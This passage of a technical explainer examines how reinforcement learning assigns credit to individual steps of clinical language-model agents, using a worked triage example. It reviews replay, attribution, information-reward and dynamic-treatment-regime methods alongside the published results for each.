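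AdaStep had higher average success than GiGPO in every combination of three models and three benchmarks, by 0.5 to 9.4 points. With the 7-billion-parameter model, AdaStep reached 97.7% on familiar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92.7% for GiGPO, and 82.4% on WebShop, compared with 77.6%. The smallest gains are within the variation between training runs. GiGPO's WebShop score differs by 2.4 points between the AdaStep paper and the original GiGPO paper, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that AdaStep is better.

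Wang and colleagues also tested the credit itself, which few papers do. From 3,666 groups of visits to the same WebShop situation, they set aside some visits to make a separate estimate of each action's advantage. AdaStep's credits were closer to these estimates than those from GiGPO or a fixed weight of 0.5.

Computing the weight requires a group to have at least two different actions with at least two returns each. When a group had too few, the best of three fallbacks was to keep GiGPO's full step advantage. In a clinic, where the agent rarely writes the same message twice, most groups would probably use this fallback.

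### Replaying from a saved point

If a situation doesn't recur, the clinic can recreate it in simulation:

1. Save everything that affects what happens next, including the conversation, the agent's instructions, the appointment system and the facts that the simulated patient hasn't yet disclosed.
2. Restore the saved point and repeat the original action several times, to check that the scores look like those of ordinary episodes.
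3. Try another action from the same point. Either force a particular one, such as U instead of R, or let the agent choose again.
4. Let the agent finish the episode, and repeat this several times for each action.
5. Have the judge score every episode without knowing which action the clinic is testing.
6. Subtract the average scores and compute the standard error of the difference.

The second check is necessary because a hosted language model may answer the same prompt differently even at its least random setting. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports how often a replay reproduces the original action, and finds that a single local model with a fixed random seed replays exactly.

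If the clinic tests m steps, tries k actions at each, runs n continuations per action and makes c judge calls per episode, it needs

continuations = m × k × n

judge calls = c × m × k × n

Comparing two actions at each step of a ten-step trajectory, with eight continuations per action, requires 10 × 2 × 8 = 160 continuations. A continuation from the first step runs for ten steps and one from the last step for only one, so the total is 880 steps, or 88 full episodes. At *ResidencyRL*'s eight judge calls per episode, scoring all 160 continuations takes 1,280 calls. A physician who spends ten minutes per continuation would need about 27 hours.

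Training needs credit for every trajectory. Yao and colleagues consider it theoretically sound but impractical to sample N − 1 extra actions at each of the T steps in all N trajectories. For eight trajectories of ten steps, this would take 8 × 7 × 10 = 560 extra continuations per task at each update.

Spreading the continuations evenly also wastes most of them. At p = 0.3, eight continuations per route give a standard error of 0.10 for the difference between U and R, which is twice the true difference. The clinic would need about 125 per route, as with a shared score. For the follow-up after U, one good and one bad example are enough to show the difference of 0.6 if the judge scores consistently. A sensible plan is to run a few continuations at every step, then use the rest where the actions seem to matter but the scores vary too much to be sure.

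Using the same random draws for both routes would reduce the noise. If the agent followed up well after U exactly when it did so after R, 84 pairs would be as informative as 125 with independent draws. Shah notes that this is hard to arrange with language models because the two conversations soon diverge.

### Why an irrelevant step can look decisive

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's software for this kind of test, can make the agent choose again at a step, force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the history, or have a different model finish the episode. The last option could distinguish a bad decision from a bad follow-up. If U scores much higher when a more competent model takes over, the problem is the agent's follow-up.

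The basic test is to let the agent choose again, but it's easy to misread. Suppose the agent confirms the patient's name, orders the urgent work-up, and then closes the case without reading the results, and the episode scores 0.3. The clinic then reruns the agent from each step in turn.

| Step chosen again | Average score | Apparent gain over 0.3 | True advantage of the original step |
|---|---|---|---|
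| Confirms the name | 0.505 | +0.205 | 0 |
| Orders the urgent work-up | 0.505 | +0.205 | −0.025 |
| Closes the case unread | 0.48 | +0.18 | −0.18 |

Confirming the name seems to matter more than ignoring the scan because going back to an early step also gives the agent another chance at every later step, including the one that caused the damage.

Shah blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. This correctly identifies the third step here. But the rule selects only one step, even if several did harm, and the result can depend on the number of continuations, because with enough of them even a trivial late mistake makes a statistically clear difference.

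The same replays also give the correct credit. Each average in the second column is the value of the situation before a step, so the credit for that step is the next value minus this one. The results are 0.505 − 0.505 = 0 for the name, 0.48 − 0.505 = −0.025 for the work-up and 0.3 − 0.48 = −0.18 for closing the case, which are the true advantages in the last column.

Small effects still take many continuations to measure this way. Distinguishing −0.025 from zero takes about 740 continuations from before the work-up and another 740 from after it. Forcing U and R and comparing them directly takes only 125 of each, because the average from the start already includes U half the time.

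### Errors that matter only together

Suppose the agent forgets to ask about allergies and later dismisses the pharmacy's warning about the prescription. The patient is harmed, but avoiding either mistake would have prevented the harm. In fresh attempts, the agent makes each mistake 30% of the time, independently of the other.

The probability of harm is 1 if both mistakes stay in place, 0.3 if one stays and the agent retries the other step, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it retries both. Retrying either step alone therefore lowers the risk by 0.70. These two reductions add up to 1.40, but retrying both steps lowers the risk by only 0.91. If the clinic instead tests each mistake while the agent retries the other step, each mistake adds 0.21 to the risk, for a total of 0.42.

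Shapley values resolve this by averaging over the orders in which the mistakes could enter:

| Order | Added by the missed question | Added by the dismissed warning |
|---|---|---|
| Missed question first | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Dismissed warning first | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| **Average** | **0.455** | **0.455** |

The shares now add up to 0.91. Shah tested the software on an artificial case with this structure and the same exact total. The software assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two mistakes and about zero to an irrelevant third step, for a sum of 0.909.

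A policy gradient should use advantages computed in the order the steps happened, while Shapley values are useful for deciding what to repair. Here the missed question raised the risk by 0.21 and the dismissed warning raised it by 0.70. The second increase was larger because the agent could still have prevented the harm until it dismissed the warning.

They also require a lot of computation. Ten steps have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the software samples only some of them. Sampling twenty orders with eight continuations for each set of fixed steps would take about 1,600 episodes. Some combinations may not make sense, such as keeping "ignores the scan result" after the agent has decided not to order a scan. Shah validated the method only on artificial cases with known answers, and excludes tools with real side effects.

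### How well language models find the decisive step

Asking a language model to read the log takes far less compute than replay. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works using Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. The model must find the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

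Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their initial labels. They worked from the logs and didn't rerun the agents, so even the reference answers are judgements about what would have happened. The best method in 2025 found the right step 14.2% of the time.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent results. The table shows the percentage of failures in which each method's first choice was the labelled step. The first column covers 124 failures of automatically designed systems, and the second covers 58 failures of a hand-built one.

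| Method | Automatically designed | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log at once | 27.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| CHIEF | 39.8 | 24.1 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 |

CHIEF uses a language model to turn the log into a graph of causes and effects. ReCast trains a small network to rank the steps using the internal activations of a 27-billion-parameter model. Both do much better than chance, but even ReCast is wrong more than half the time. Jin and colleagues didn't test the strongest language models now available, which might do better.

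On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna found 63.6% of the labelled steps and ReCast found 91.4%. ReCast had trained on other failures from that benchmark, but on a separate dataset for the original Who&When. A clinic will therefore probably get good results only if it can label many of its own agent's failures. The same caution applies to DRACO's attributions, which also come from reading a log.

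### Repairing a step as a test

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) tests whether a step is responsible for a failure by trying to repair that step. A language model proposes three small corrections to each step of a failed episode. If any correction makes the episode succeed, the step counts as responsible, and the smallest successful correction becomes a training example.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. The rate was 52.4% on school maths, 44.5% on medical browsing, 41.2% on programming and 21.9% on hard web questions. On programming, asking the model to revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, though with larger changes.

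These numbers need some caution because the main experiments reran the rest of the episode only for programming. For the other tasks, a language model predicted whether the correction would have worked. In a manual check of 30 repairs on each browsing benchmark, about 91% and 86% of the predicted successes were right. The model that wrote the corrections also saw the correct answer. When it couldn't see the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 points on the web questions and 6 points on medical browsing, so many of those repairs may depend on knowing the answer.

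Three attempts per step can also make an irrelevant step look like the cause of a failure if the agent's later choices are random. Suppose the clinic corrects the spelling of the patient's name and runs the agent three times from that point. If each continuation has a 30% chance of success, at least one of the three will succeed in 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of cases.

*EDIT* (2026) trains a language model to mark students' answers. When the model gives a wrong mark, the method picks a faulty step in its reasoning, rewrites that step and samples four continuations. On a set of biology answers, at least one continuation reached the right mark in 33.5% of cases. In a control that rewrote a random step from a similar position, the figure was 30.0%, so most of the apparent success did not depend on picking the right step.

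### An audit for any credit method

A clinic can combine these tests to audit its credit method, whether that is a formula, a judge or a critic.

1. **Count uniform credit.** Go through a few hundred stored trajectories and count those in which every step gets the same credit. Count steps with no step-level signal too. This needs no new episodes, and it would have exposed the many unanimous verdicts under DRACO's fixed rubric.
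2. **Plant known errors.** Take good trajectories, force one error at a chosen step and let the agent finish. Include some pairs of errors that do harm only together, and some harmless changes, such as a reworded greeting. Check by replay that the errors really lower the score. Then count how often the planted step gets the lowest credit, compared with one time in ten for a random guess in a ten-step episode.
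3. **Replay a sample of ordinary steps.** Choose early and late steps from each route, including steps that got almost no credit. Estimate the value before and after each one.
4. **Compare signs and ranks.** Check whether the assigned credit has the same sign as the replay estimate, leaving out steps whose estimate is too close to zero to call. Then check whether the two put the steps in the same order.

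To measure noise, the clinic should compare signs for single episodes. To detect bias, it should compare them again after averaging the credit for each action in the same situation. Given enough replays, an audit of the clinic's first step at p = 0.3 would give these results.

| Credit method | Right sign in single episodes | Average for U | Average for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact advantage | 100% | −0.025 | +0.025 |
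| Shared score | 50% | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| DRACO's rule | 15% | +0.142 | +0.026 |
| Critic 0.05 too high after U | 50% | +0.025 | +0.025 |

The shared score and the faulty critic do equally well in single episodes. Only the averages show that more data would fix the shared score but not the critic.

Replaying 20 steps, with 30 continuations from before each step and 30 from after it, takes 1,200 episodes. In the clinic's noisiest situation, this audit would detect effects of about 0.14 or more. That is enough to catch serious errors in the credit for follow-up, but the triage choice needs a separate, larger test. The clinic should repeat the audit when the agent has changed noticeably.

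Planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own, so a good result in the second test isn't enough by itself. An error also often leads to later ones, so *InT* (2026), which corrects mistakes in maths solutions, replaces only the first wrong step. If the credit method assigns blame to a consequence of a planted error, the auditors should record that separately from blame assigned to an unrelated step.

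### When episodes can't be replayed

The clinic can't rerun a triage decision with a real patient, and planting errors in real care would be unethical. It can instead replay the case with a simulated patient, as long as it checks the simulation against real records. If simulated patients answer every question fully and real ones don't, replay will overstate the value of asking questions. Replaying customer-service cases raises a similar problem with refunds and emails, which the company can solve by recording what the agent tried to send without sending it.

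Real episodes also contain natural comparisons, because the agent sometimes acts differently in similar cases. But comparing average scores by triage choice can mislead. If the agent sends sicker patients for urgent work-ups, those episodes may score lower just because the patients were harder to treat. The clinic should therefore record everything the agent saw and the probability it gave to each option, then weight each episode by one divided by the probability of the action taken. If the agent ordered an urgent work-up with probability 0.2, that episode counts five times.

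This correction works when the agent's choice depended only on recorded information, but it becomes very noisy when the probabilities are small. The clinic can make it more reliable by randomising decisions when its doctors consider both options acceptable, such as whether to check on a patient after one day or two. For riskier choices, it can ask two experts to judge the decision without seeing the outcome, and give the step extra credit or blame only if they agree. Otherwise, the shared score is safer than step credit that nobody can test.

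## Crediting early diagnostic and triage choices

Most of the methods so far assign credit to the clinic agent's follow-up better than to its initial triage choice. The follow-up leads straight to a score, whereas most of the triage choice's value depends on what the agent does afterwards. Each episode also records only one route, so if the agent orders the urgent work-up (U), the record doesn't show how the same patient would have fared with a routine booking (R).

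### The same choice at other levels of skill

If the agent follows up well with probability p on either route, U averages 0.3 + 0.6p and R averages 0.5 + 0.1p, so U is better only when p is above 0.4. The last column gives the number of episodes per route needed for the true difference to equal two standard errors.

| p | U | R | U minus R | Episodes per route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.51 | −0.15 | 6 |
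| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | no difference to find |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.56 | +0.10 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.59 | +0.25 | 3 |

The choice is hardest to learn when p is near 0.4, but a mistake there does almost no harm. The risk is greater for a very weak agent. At p = 0.1, six episodes on each route are enough to show that U scores badly, so training steers the agent away from urgent work-ups fastest when it has the most to learn about handling them.

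Decision theorists measure what a test is worth by its *value of information*, which is how much the expected score rises if the decision maker sees the result before acting:

value = E[ max over actions of E(score | action, result) ] − max over actions of E(score | action) − cost of the test

The first term assumes that the decision maker uses every result as well as possible. In the earlier example, where one patient in five has appendicitis, a scan subtracts 0.05 for every patient, and acting on the result adds 0.45 for a patient who has the disease. The scan is worth +0.04 on average if the decision maker always acts on the result. If the agent acts on only 30% of results, the scan is worth 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.3 − 0.05 = −0.023. Under this scoring, scanning is worthwhile only if the agent acts on at least 56% of results.

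A test can also be informative but have no value. If two diseases have the same treatment, a test that tells them apart doesn't improve the decision.

### How training can abandon the better route

Reading a scan and advising on an appointment are different skills, so suppose the agent learns them separately. Its follow-up after R stays at 0.3, which makes R worth 0.53, and p now refers only to its follow-up after U. U breaks even at p = 0.38. Write u for the probability of choosing U, and let x and y be the adjustable numbers that set u and p. The expected updates are proportional to

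change in x = u(1 − u)(0.6p − 0.23)

change in y = k × u × p(1 − p) × 0.6

where k is how fast the agent learns the follow-up relative to the first choice. The second line contains u because the agent practises reading results only when it orders tests. An agent that orders fewer tests therefore improves more slowly at the skill that would make tests worth ordering.

The next table follows these updates exactly, without sampling noise, from u = 0.5 until the follow-up breaks even.

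| p at the start | Relative speed k | Probability of U at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 49% |
| 0.3 | 1/20 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.06% |

At p = 0.3, the agent is fairly safe unless the follow-up is much harder to learn than the triage choice. In the last row, it chooses U about once in 1,750 episodes. It would still recover eventually with exact updates, but in practice, with batches of 128 episodes, only about one update in 14 would include an urgent work-up, so the agent might never recover.

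An expert's grade can prevent this. If only the expert's grades (+0.15 for U and −0.15 for R) train the first choice, the agent in the last row chooses U 95% of the time when its follow-up breaks even.

Meanwhile, at p = 0.3, the agent loses an average of 0.05 points on each episode that moves from R to U, or 50 points over 1,000 such episodes. If the practice raises follow-up on both routes to 0.9, each urgent work-up then scores 0.25 more than a routine booking, and 200 episodes recover the loss. If follow-up never improves, the agent keeps losing 0.05 per episode. These mistakes do little harm in a simulation, but with real patients, the 1,000 episodes would include hundreds of people whose test results nobody read.

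### Too much credit, or too little

Luck is the most familiar cause of over-credit. It averages out over many episodes, but only if the clinic keeps the low-scoring ones. If the clinic trains the agent to imitate only episodes that scored above 0.7, every example starts with U. The agent may copy the easy step of ordering tests without learning to handle the results.

A broad criterion can keep giving an early step too much credit throughout training. In DRACO's logged rollout, one criterion that cited six of the seven steps gave the first two the largest shares of the credit.

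A route can also look good because it has easier criteria. When the clinic stopped applying its criterion about reading test results to routine bookings, R's lead at p = 0.3 grew from 0.05 to 0.11, though the agent behaved the same way.

By contrast, discounting lowers the credit for early choices, especially on longer routes, and a proper work-up usually takes longer. Weak follow-up also lowers the credit for U, but this is an error only if the clinic wants to know whether the patient needed the tests. Tests that rule something out can lose credit in two ways, because the judge may reward only positive findings and each clear scan also carries a 0.05 score penalty.

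### One neglected work-up under different methods

The episode in which the agent orders the urgent work-up but closes the case without reading the results scores 0.3. The second column shows the credit each method gives the decision to order the work-up in this episode, for an agent at p = 0.3 that chooses the two routes equally often. The other columns show the average credit for U minus the average credit for R, again with the same p on both routes.

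| Method | Credit for U in this episode | U minus R at p = 0.3 | U minus R at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | −0.025 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| Shared score | −0.205 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| Shared score, discounted at 0.9 per step | −0.18 | −0.045 | +0.225 |
| DRACO's rule | 0 | +0.12 | +0.32 |
| Points earned at the step itself | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Expert's grade, assuming good follow-up | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
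| Critic trained at p = 0.3 and never updated | −0.025 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Exact hindsight ratio | −0.35 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| Replay of both routes, many continuations | −0.025 | −0.05 | +0.25 |

The shared score gives this episode far too much blame but ranks the routes correctly at both levels of skill. Points earned at the step itself favour R and the expert's grade favours U, whatever the agent does with the results.

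The hindsight ratio fails at p = 0.9 for a different reason. It counts an episode as a success if a clinician follows the case to completion, which happens in 90% of episodes after U and 100% after R. This definition ignores the extra points for a same-day examination, so even an exact calculation wrongly ranks R above U.

### Clinical agents that learn to ask less

In real training, agents drop useful investigations because they are penalized in every case but help only in some. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) shows this in three simulations small enough to compute the best possible policy. The agent decides on a medication refill, investigates chest or abdominal pain, or sets the dose of a blood thinner. It starts with an incomplete case, asks for findings one at a time, and then commits to an action. Its score is the utility of that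 action for the patient's hidden condition, minus a penalty of 0.03 per question. The best policy asks a question only if the possible answers would improve the decision by more than this penalty.

Training MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO with a shared score raised the average score on the work-up task from 0.251 to 0.285 over three training runs. But the number of questions the agent asked per case fell from 2.5 to 1.8, while the best policy asks 3.9.

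The risk is clearer in the refill task. After imitating 800 example dialogues, the agent averaged 2.8 questions and a utility of 0.318. GRPO then cut the questions to 1.3 and raised average utility to 0.431, but utility for high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Only 7 of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the agent could gain more by asking the other 53 fewer questions. This was a single training run, and the researchers chose the utilities themselves, but the same incentive would exist in a real clinic.

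Subtracting the cost of tests from the reward doesn't always do harm. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on hospital records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis or one of three other abdominal diseases. One part of the agent proposes a diagnosis and states its confidence, and another orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. Both parts use the same language model, and training alternates between improving the diagnoses, calibrating the confidence and improving the choice of actions. The reward for the action choices is positive for a correct final diagnosis and negative for a wrong one, minus the cost of the tests. GRPO applies this reward to the whole sequence of tests.

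| System | Mean accuracy over the four diseases | Average cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| Trained without test costs | 82.3% | $1,428 |
| Trained with test costs | 81.3% | $1,296 |

Charging for tests saved $132 per patient and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. In the version without test costs, accuracy was 78.5% when the part that states a diagnosis and confidence was removed, so stating a hypothesis seems to help the agent choose tests.

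These results are weaker evidence about triage than they seem. Every patient in the data has one of the four diseases, so the agent never learns when to leave a patient untested. The records also contain only tests that the patient's doctors ordered, and the simulator marks any other test as unavailable. Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can therefore learn to skip unnecessary tests but can't discover new strategies.

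### Paying for information

Murphy and Saenz also tried rewarding questions for reducing uncertainty. After each answer, they compute the probabilities of the patient's possible conditions and the *entropy* H of those probabilities, a measure of how uncertain they are. The training reward becomes

R = utility − 0.03 × number of questions + λ Σₜ (Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ)

Despite its name, credit-assignment GRPO gives every question in a dialogue the same credit. The rewards sum to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, and GRPO applies that total to the entire dialogue.

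On the work-up task, this raised the average score to 0.313, from 0.285 with the shared score alone. For moderately ill patients, the share of cases in which at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best policy's score rose from 38% to 67%. The effect on emergencies is unknown because the test set contained only two high-risk cases. The agent still asked only 2.1 questions on average.

The dosing task shows how sensitive the method is to λ. The best policy there asks about 2.8 questions.

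| λ | Questions per case | Cases with only one question | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

A useful question in this task lowers the entropy by about 0.33, so λ must be about 0.1 for the reward to offset the penalty for asking. At that setting the agent asked about the right number of questions, but it scored slightly lower than with no reward for information. Asking the right number of questions is evidently not enough if the agent asks the wrong ones or misuses the answers.

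In triage, rewarding reductions in entropy can also penalize a question that uncovers a possible serious illness. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of appendicitis and an alarming answer raises this to 50%. The entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.69, so at λ = 0.2 the question gets a reward of −0.10, even though the answer may have saved the patient's life. A question can't increase entropy on average over its possible answers, but the penalized dialogues are often those with sick patients. Murphy and Saenz suggest rewarding a question for the chance that its answer changes the best action, which would be closer to the value of information.

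Instead of measuring uncertainty, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAction*, check whether a test leads the agent astray. Their agent orders one test per turn for up to eight turns and states its best diagnosis after each. A medical knowledge graph gives the distance between that diagnosis and the correct one. A test counts if the original case report includes it and the agent's next diagnosis is no farther from the truth. The test reward is

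number of tests that count / number of different tests that the agent ordered or the report includes

with a cap of 0.4, and a correct final diagnosis earns 1. Suppose the agent orders four tests, three of which are among the six in the report. If one of those three is followed by a worse diagnosis, the reward is 2/7, or 0.29. A reward for overlap alone would be 3/7.

Hsu and colleagues found that 15.2% of tests were followed by a worse diagnosis when the agent was rewarded for overlap alone, compared with 4.6% under the new reward. Their 27-billion-parameter agent's accuracy rose from 46% to 77% on one set of cases and from 45% to 73% on another, though these gains include the effect of first training it to imitate examples. They added these reinforcement-learning experiments after peer review of the original paper.

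The rule doesn't require progress, so unlike methods that reward only positive findings, it can credit a test that rules out a rival diagnosis and leaves a correct one in place. But an agent that never revises its diagnosis also always satisfies the rule, so the fall from 15.2% to 4.6% could be partly due to the agent revising less often. The larger reward for the final diagnosis should discourage this.

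The rule also accounts for effects only one turn ahead, so a scan gets no extra credit for making a decisive biopsy possible three turns later.

A judge can also grade a test request before any result comes back. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for pathology cases in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Their model lists possible diagnoses and proposes tests, and a larger model awards 0.1 if the tests could tell the listed diagnoses apart. The rest of the reward depends on the correct diagnosis's position in the list and the list's length. If the correct diagnosis is first in a list of three, this part of the reward is 0.73 in the first turn and 0.56 once test results are available, because long lists are then penalised more heavily.

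The small bonus doesn't depend on the test's result, so a sensible test that comes back negative still earns it. But it does depend on the model's own list of diseases, and very different diseases are easy to tell apart. It also doesn't measure whether the tests improved the later diagnosis, because Hua and colleagues used their test simulator offline and left full multi-turn training to future work.

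Hua and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model included the correct diagnosis in its first list in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.3% for an untrained 32-billion-parameter model. After test results arrived, it chose the correct final diagnosis in 38.2% of cases, compared with 48.2% for a stronger 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They attribute the remaining gap to the difficulty of ruling diseases out. Their ablation varies the diagnosis reward but not the test bonus, so the bonus may have contributed little.

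### Step credit in a longer work-up

The closest experiment to a long clinical trajectory is *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). Its agent makes 20 to 30 decisions per case, choosing among questions to the patient, 21 physical examinations, 42 tests and eight specialist departments. Each action changes what the agent can do next. For example, to get a specialist's report on a scan, the agent must order the scan and also send it to the right department. An agent can order the right test and still learn nothing from it, like the clinic agent that never reads its results.

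If d is the credit for a correct diagnosis and c is the share of available imaging reports that the agent obtained, the reward in cases with images is

R = d × (0.10 + 0.90√c)

A correct diagnosis scores 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them, and 1 with all of them. Reports add nothing to the score if the diagnosis is wrong. This scoring discourages lucky guesses and gives the agent little reason to collect reports for their own sake.

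Zhan and colleagues adapt GiGPO to compare decisions made in different consultations on the same case, at points where the consultations match in phase, progress and evidence. In this step-level comparison, they multiply the final reward by 0.99 for every remaining step. A reward of 1 shrinks to 0.74 with 30 steps remaining and to 0.90 with 10. A 10-step consultation that reaches the correct diagnosis with only 64% of the reports therefore gives its first decision as much step credit as a correct 30-step consultation with all of them. The trajectory-level advantage isn't discounted, which limits this bias toward short consultations.

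On 2,500 test cases, the agent trained with step credit diagnosed 37.1% correctly, compared with 34.5% for GRPO and 24.7% before reinforcement learning. These are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 1.1 points with step credit and 1.6 for GRPO, so the gain from step credit is probably real but small. Both agents obtained about 73% of the available findings, and the GRPO agent took slightly more actions that revealed something new, so the gain didn't come from more thorough investigation.

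As in the original GiGPO, the step-level comparison adds little at the very first decision.

### Borrowing from dynamic treatment regimes

Medical statisticians have worked on chains of decisions like this since the 1980s. They call a set of rules for the whole chain a *dynamic treatment regime*. Each stage of care has one rule, which maps what the doctor knows at that stage to a treatment. James Robins developed ways to estimate the effect of a sequence of treatments from patient records. Susan Murphy (not the Murphy of the refill study) developed methods for finding the best regime and trial designs for comparing regimes.

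Robins's work deals with events that an early choice influences and that then influence a later choice. Suppose worsening pain on the second day prompts a call to a surgeon, and an early work-up makes worsening less likely. If the clinic compares only patients with the same pain on the second day, it will miss part of the benefit of the early work-up. If it ignores the pain, calling a surgeon will look harmful, because surgeons see the sicker patients. Robins's *g-formula* avoids both problems. It estimates how likely each level of pain is after each first choice and what score each later treatment would lead to at that level, then averages the scores using those probabilities. This works on real records only if they include everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcome.

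To find the best regime, the clinic instead uses *backward induction*. It starts with the last decision, where the best follow-up scores 0.9 after U and 0.6 after R. It then makes the first choice assuming the best follow-up will come next, and selects U. Murphy uses *regret* to mean the loss from an action when all later decisions are optimal. Here R has a regret of 0.3 and U has none. Regret resembles an advantage computed with the best continuation instead of the agent's own.

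This gives the clinic a target to train towards, but it can mislead if the best follow-up isn't achievable. If the surgeon answers only three calls in ten, the agent can average at most 0.48 after U, and backward induction selects R.

Murphy's trial design, the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, randomises people again at each stage. In simulation, the clinic could first randomise cases to U or R and then randomise the follow-up to the agent or a nurse who never misses a result. At p = 0.3, the averages would be:

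| | Agent follows up | Nurse follows up |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent work-up | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Routine booking | 0.53 | 0.60 |

An experiment that randomised only the first choice, with the agent always following up, would favour R. The second randomisation shows that the clinic should order the work-up and change who reads the results. The two cells in which the agent follows up need about 125 episodes each. With real patients, doctors can randomise a stage only if they consider every option in it acceptable, so they could not randomise whether someone with signs of appendicitis gets a same-day examination.

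### Remedies and their limits

Before choosing a remedy, the clinic should find out whether the agent ever follows the better route successfully. Murphy and Saenz run two checks before training. They compare the best policy with the best fixed action to see whether asking questions can help at all. They also sample twelve attempts per case to see whether any comes close to the best policy's score.

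The second check is easy to pass. The clinic agent at p = 0.3 chooses U and follows up well in 15% of episodes, so it has an 86% chance of doing so at least once in twelve attempts. Passing the check shows only that training has something to reinforce. In one experiment, Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the agent's initial training. In each of the 14 high-risk test cases, at least one of the agent's twelve attempts still succeeded. After reinforcement learning with the information reward, at least one attempt succeeded in only 14% of those cases, though the average high-risk score rose from −0.285 to +0.092. If the demonstrations leave out emergencies, adding them is better than expecting reinforcement learning to make up for their absence.

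If both routes occur but the rollout groups are unbalanced, the clinic can assign the first choices itself, giving each group of sixteen eight urgent work-ups and eight routine bookings. It then compares each follow-up with others on the same route, and trains the first choice on the difference between the two route averages. It should multiply that difference by u(1 − u), as in the earlier update, because the agent didn't make these first choices. At p = 0.3, the difference between two averages of eight has a standard error of 0.10, so the clinic has to pool about 16 such groups, which makes sense only for patients with similar symptoms.

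When the agent has nearly stopped choosing U, requiring U in a minimum share of episodes lets it keep training on what follows. Requiring U in 20% of a batch of 128 gives about 26 urgent work-ups per update. For the agent whose follow-up after U is good only one time in ten, this lowers the average score during training by about 0.03. The forced episodes can train the follow-up in the usual way, since the agent still chooses that step itself. These episodes should be run in simulation or under a doctor's supervision.

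It is usually better to train the follow-up first. The clinic starts episodes after U, when the results are already available, and doesn't train the triage choice until follow-up is well above break-even. Good and bad follow-ups differ by 0.6, so the agent gets a clear signal from a few episodes.

The clinic has to keep checking afterwards because the agent in the refill experiment already had a careful routine when GRPO began and lost much of it. On the work-up task, Murphy and Saenz also trained the questions separately from the final decision. The agent then asked 4.4 questions at its best checkpoint and 5.0 at the end. At that best checkpoint, at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best policy's score for 4% of healthy patients, compared with 48% earlier. A clinic that trains follow-up only on urgent work-ups should therefore add patients who turn out to need nothing, and watch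 for unnecessary tests.

An expert can grade the triage choice from the opening message alone. This avoids outcome bias, because ordering a scan earns the same credit whether the result is clear or abnormal. The grade is most useful as a temporary aid while the follow-up improves. If it is added to a shared score at p = 0.3, it must favour U by more than 0.05 to change the agent's preference. The clinic can reduce it to zero once U scores higher in recent episodes without it.

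Before training begins, the clinic should set a date by which the follow-up after U should reach break-even. If it hasn't by then, the expert's grade is rewarding the agent for sending patients down a route the agent handles badly.
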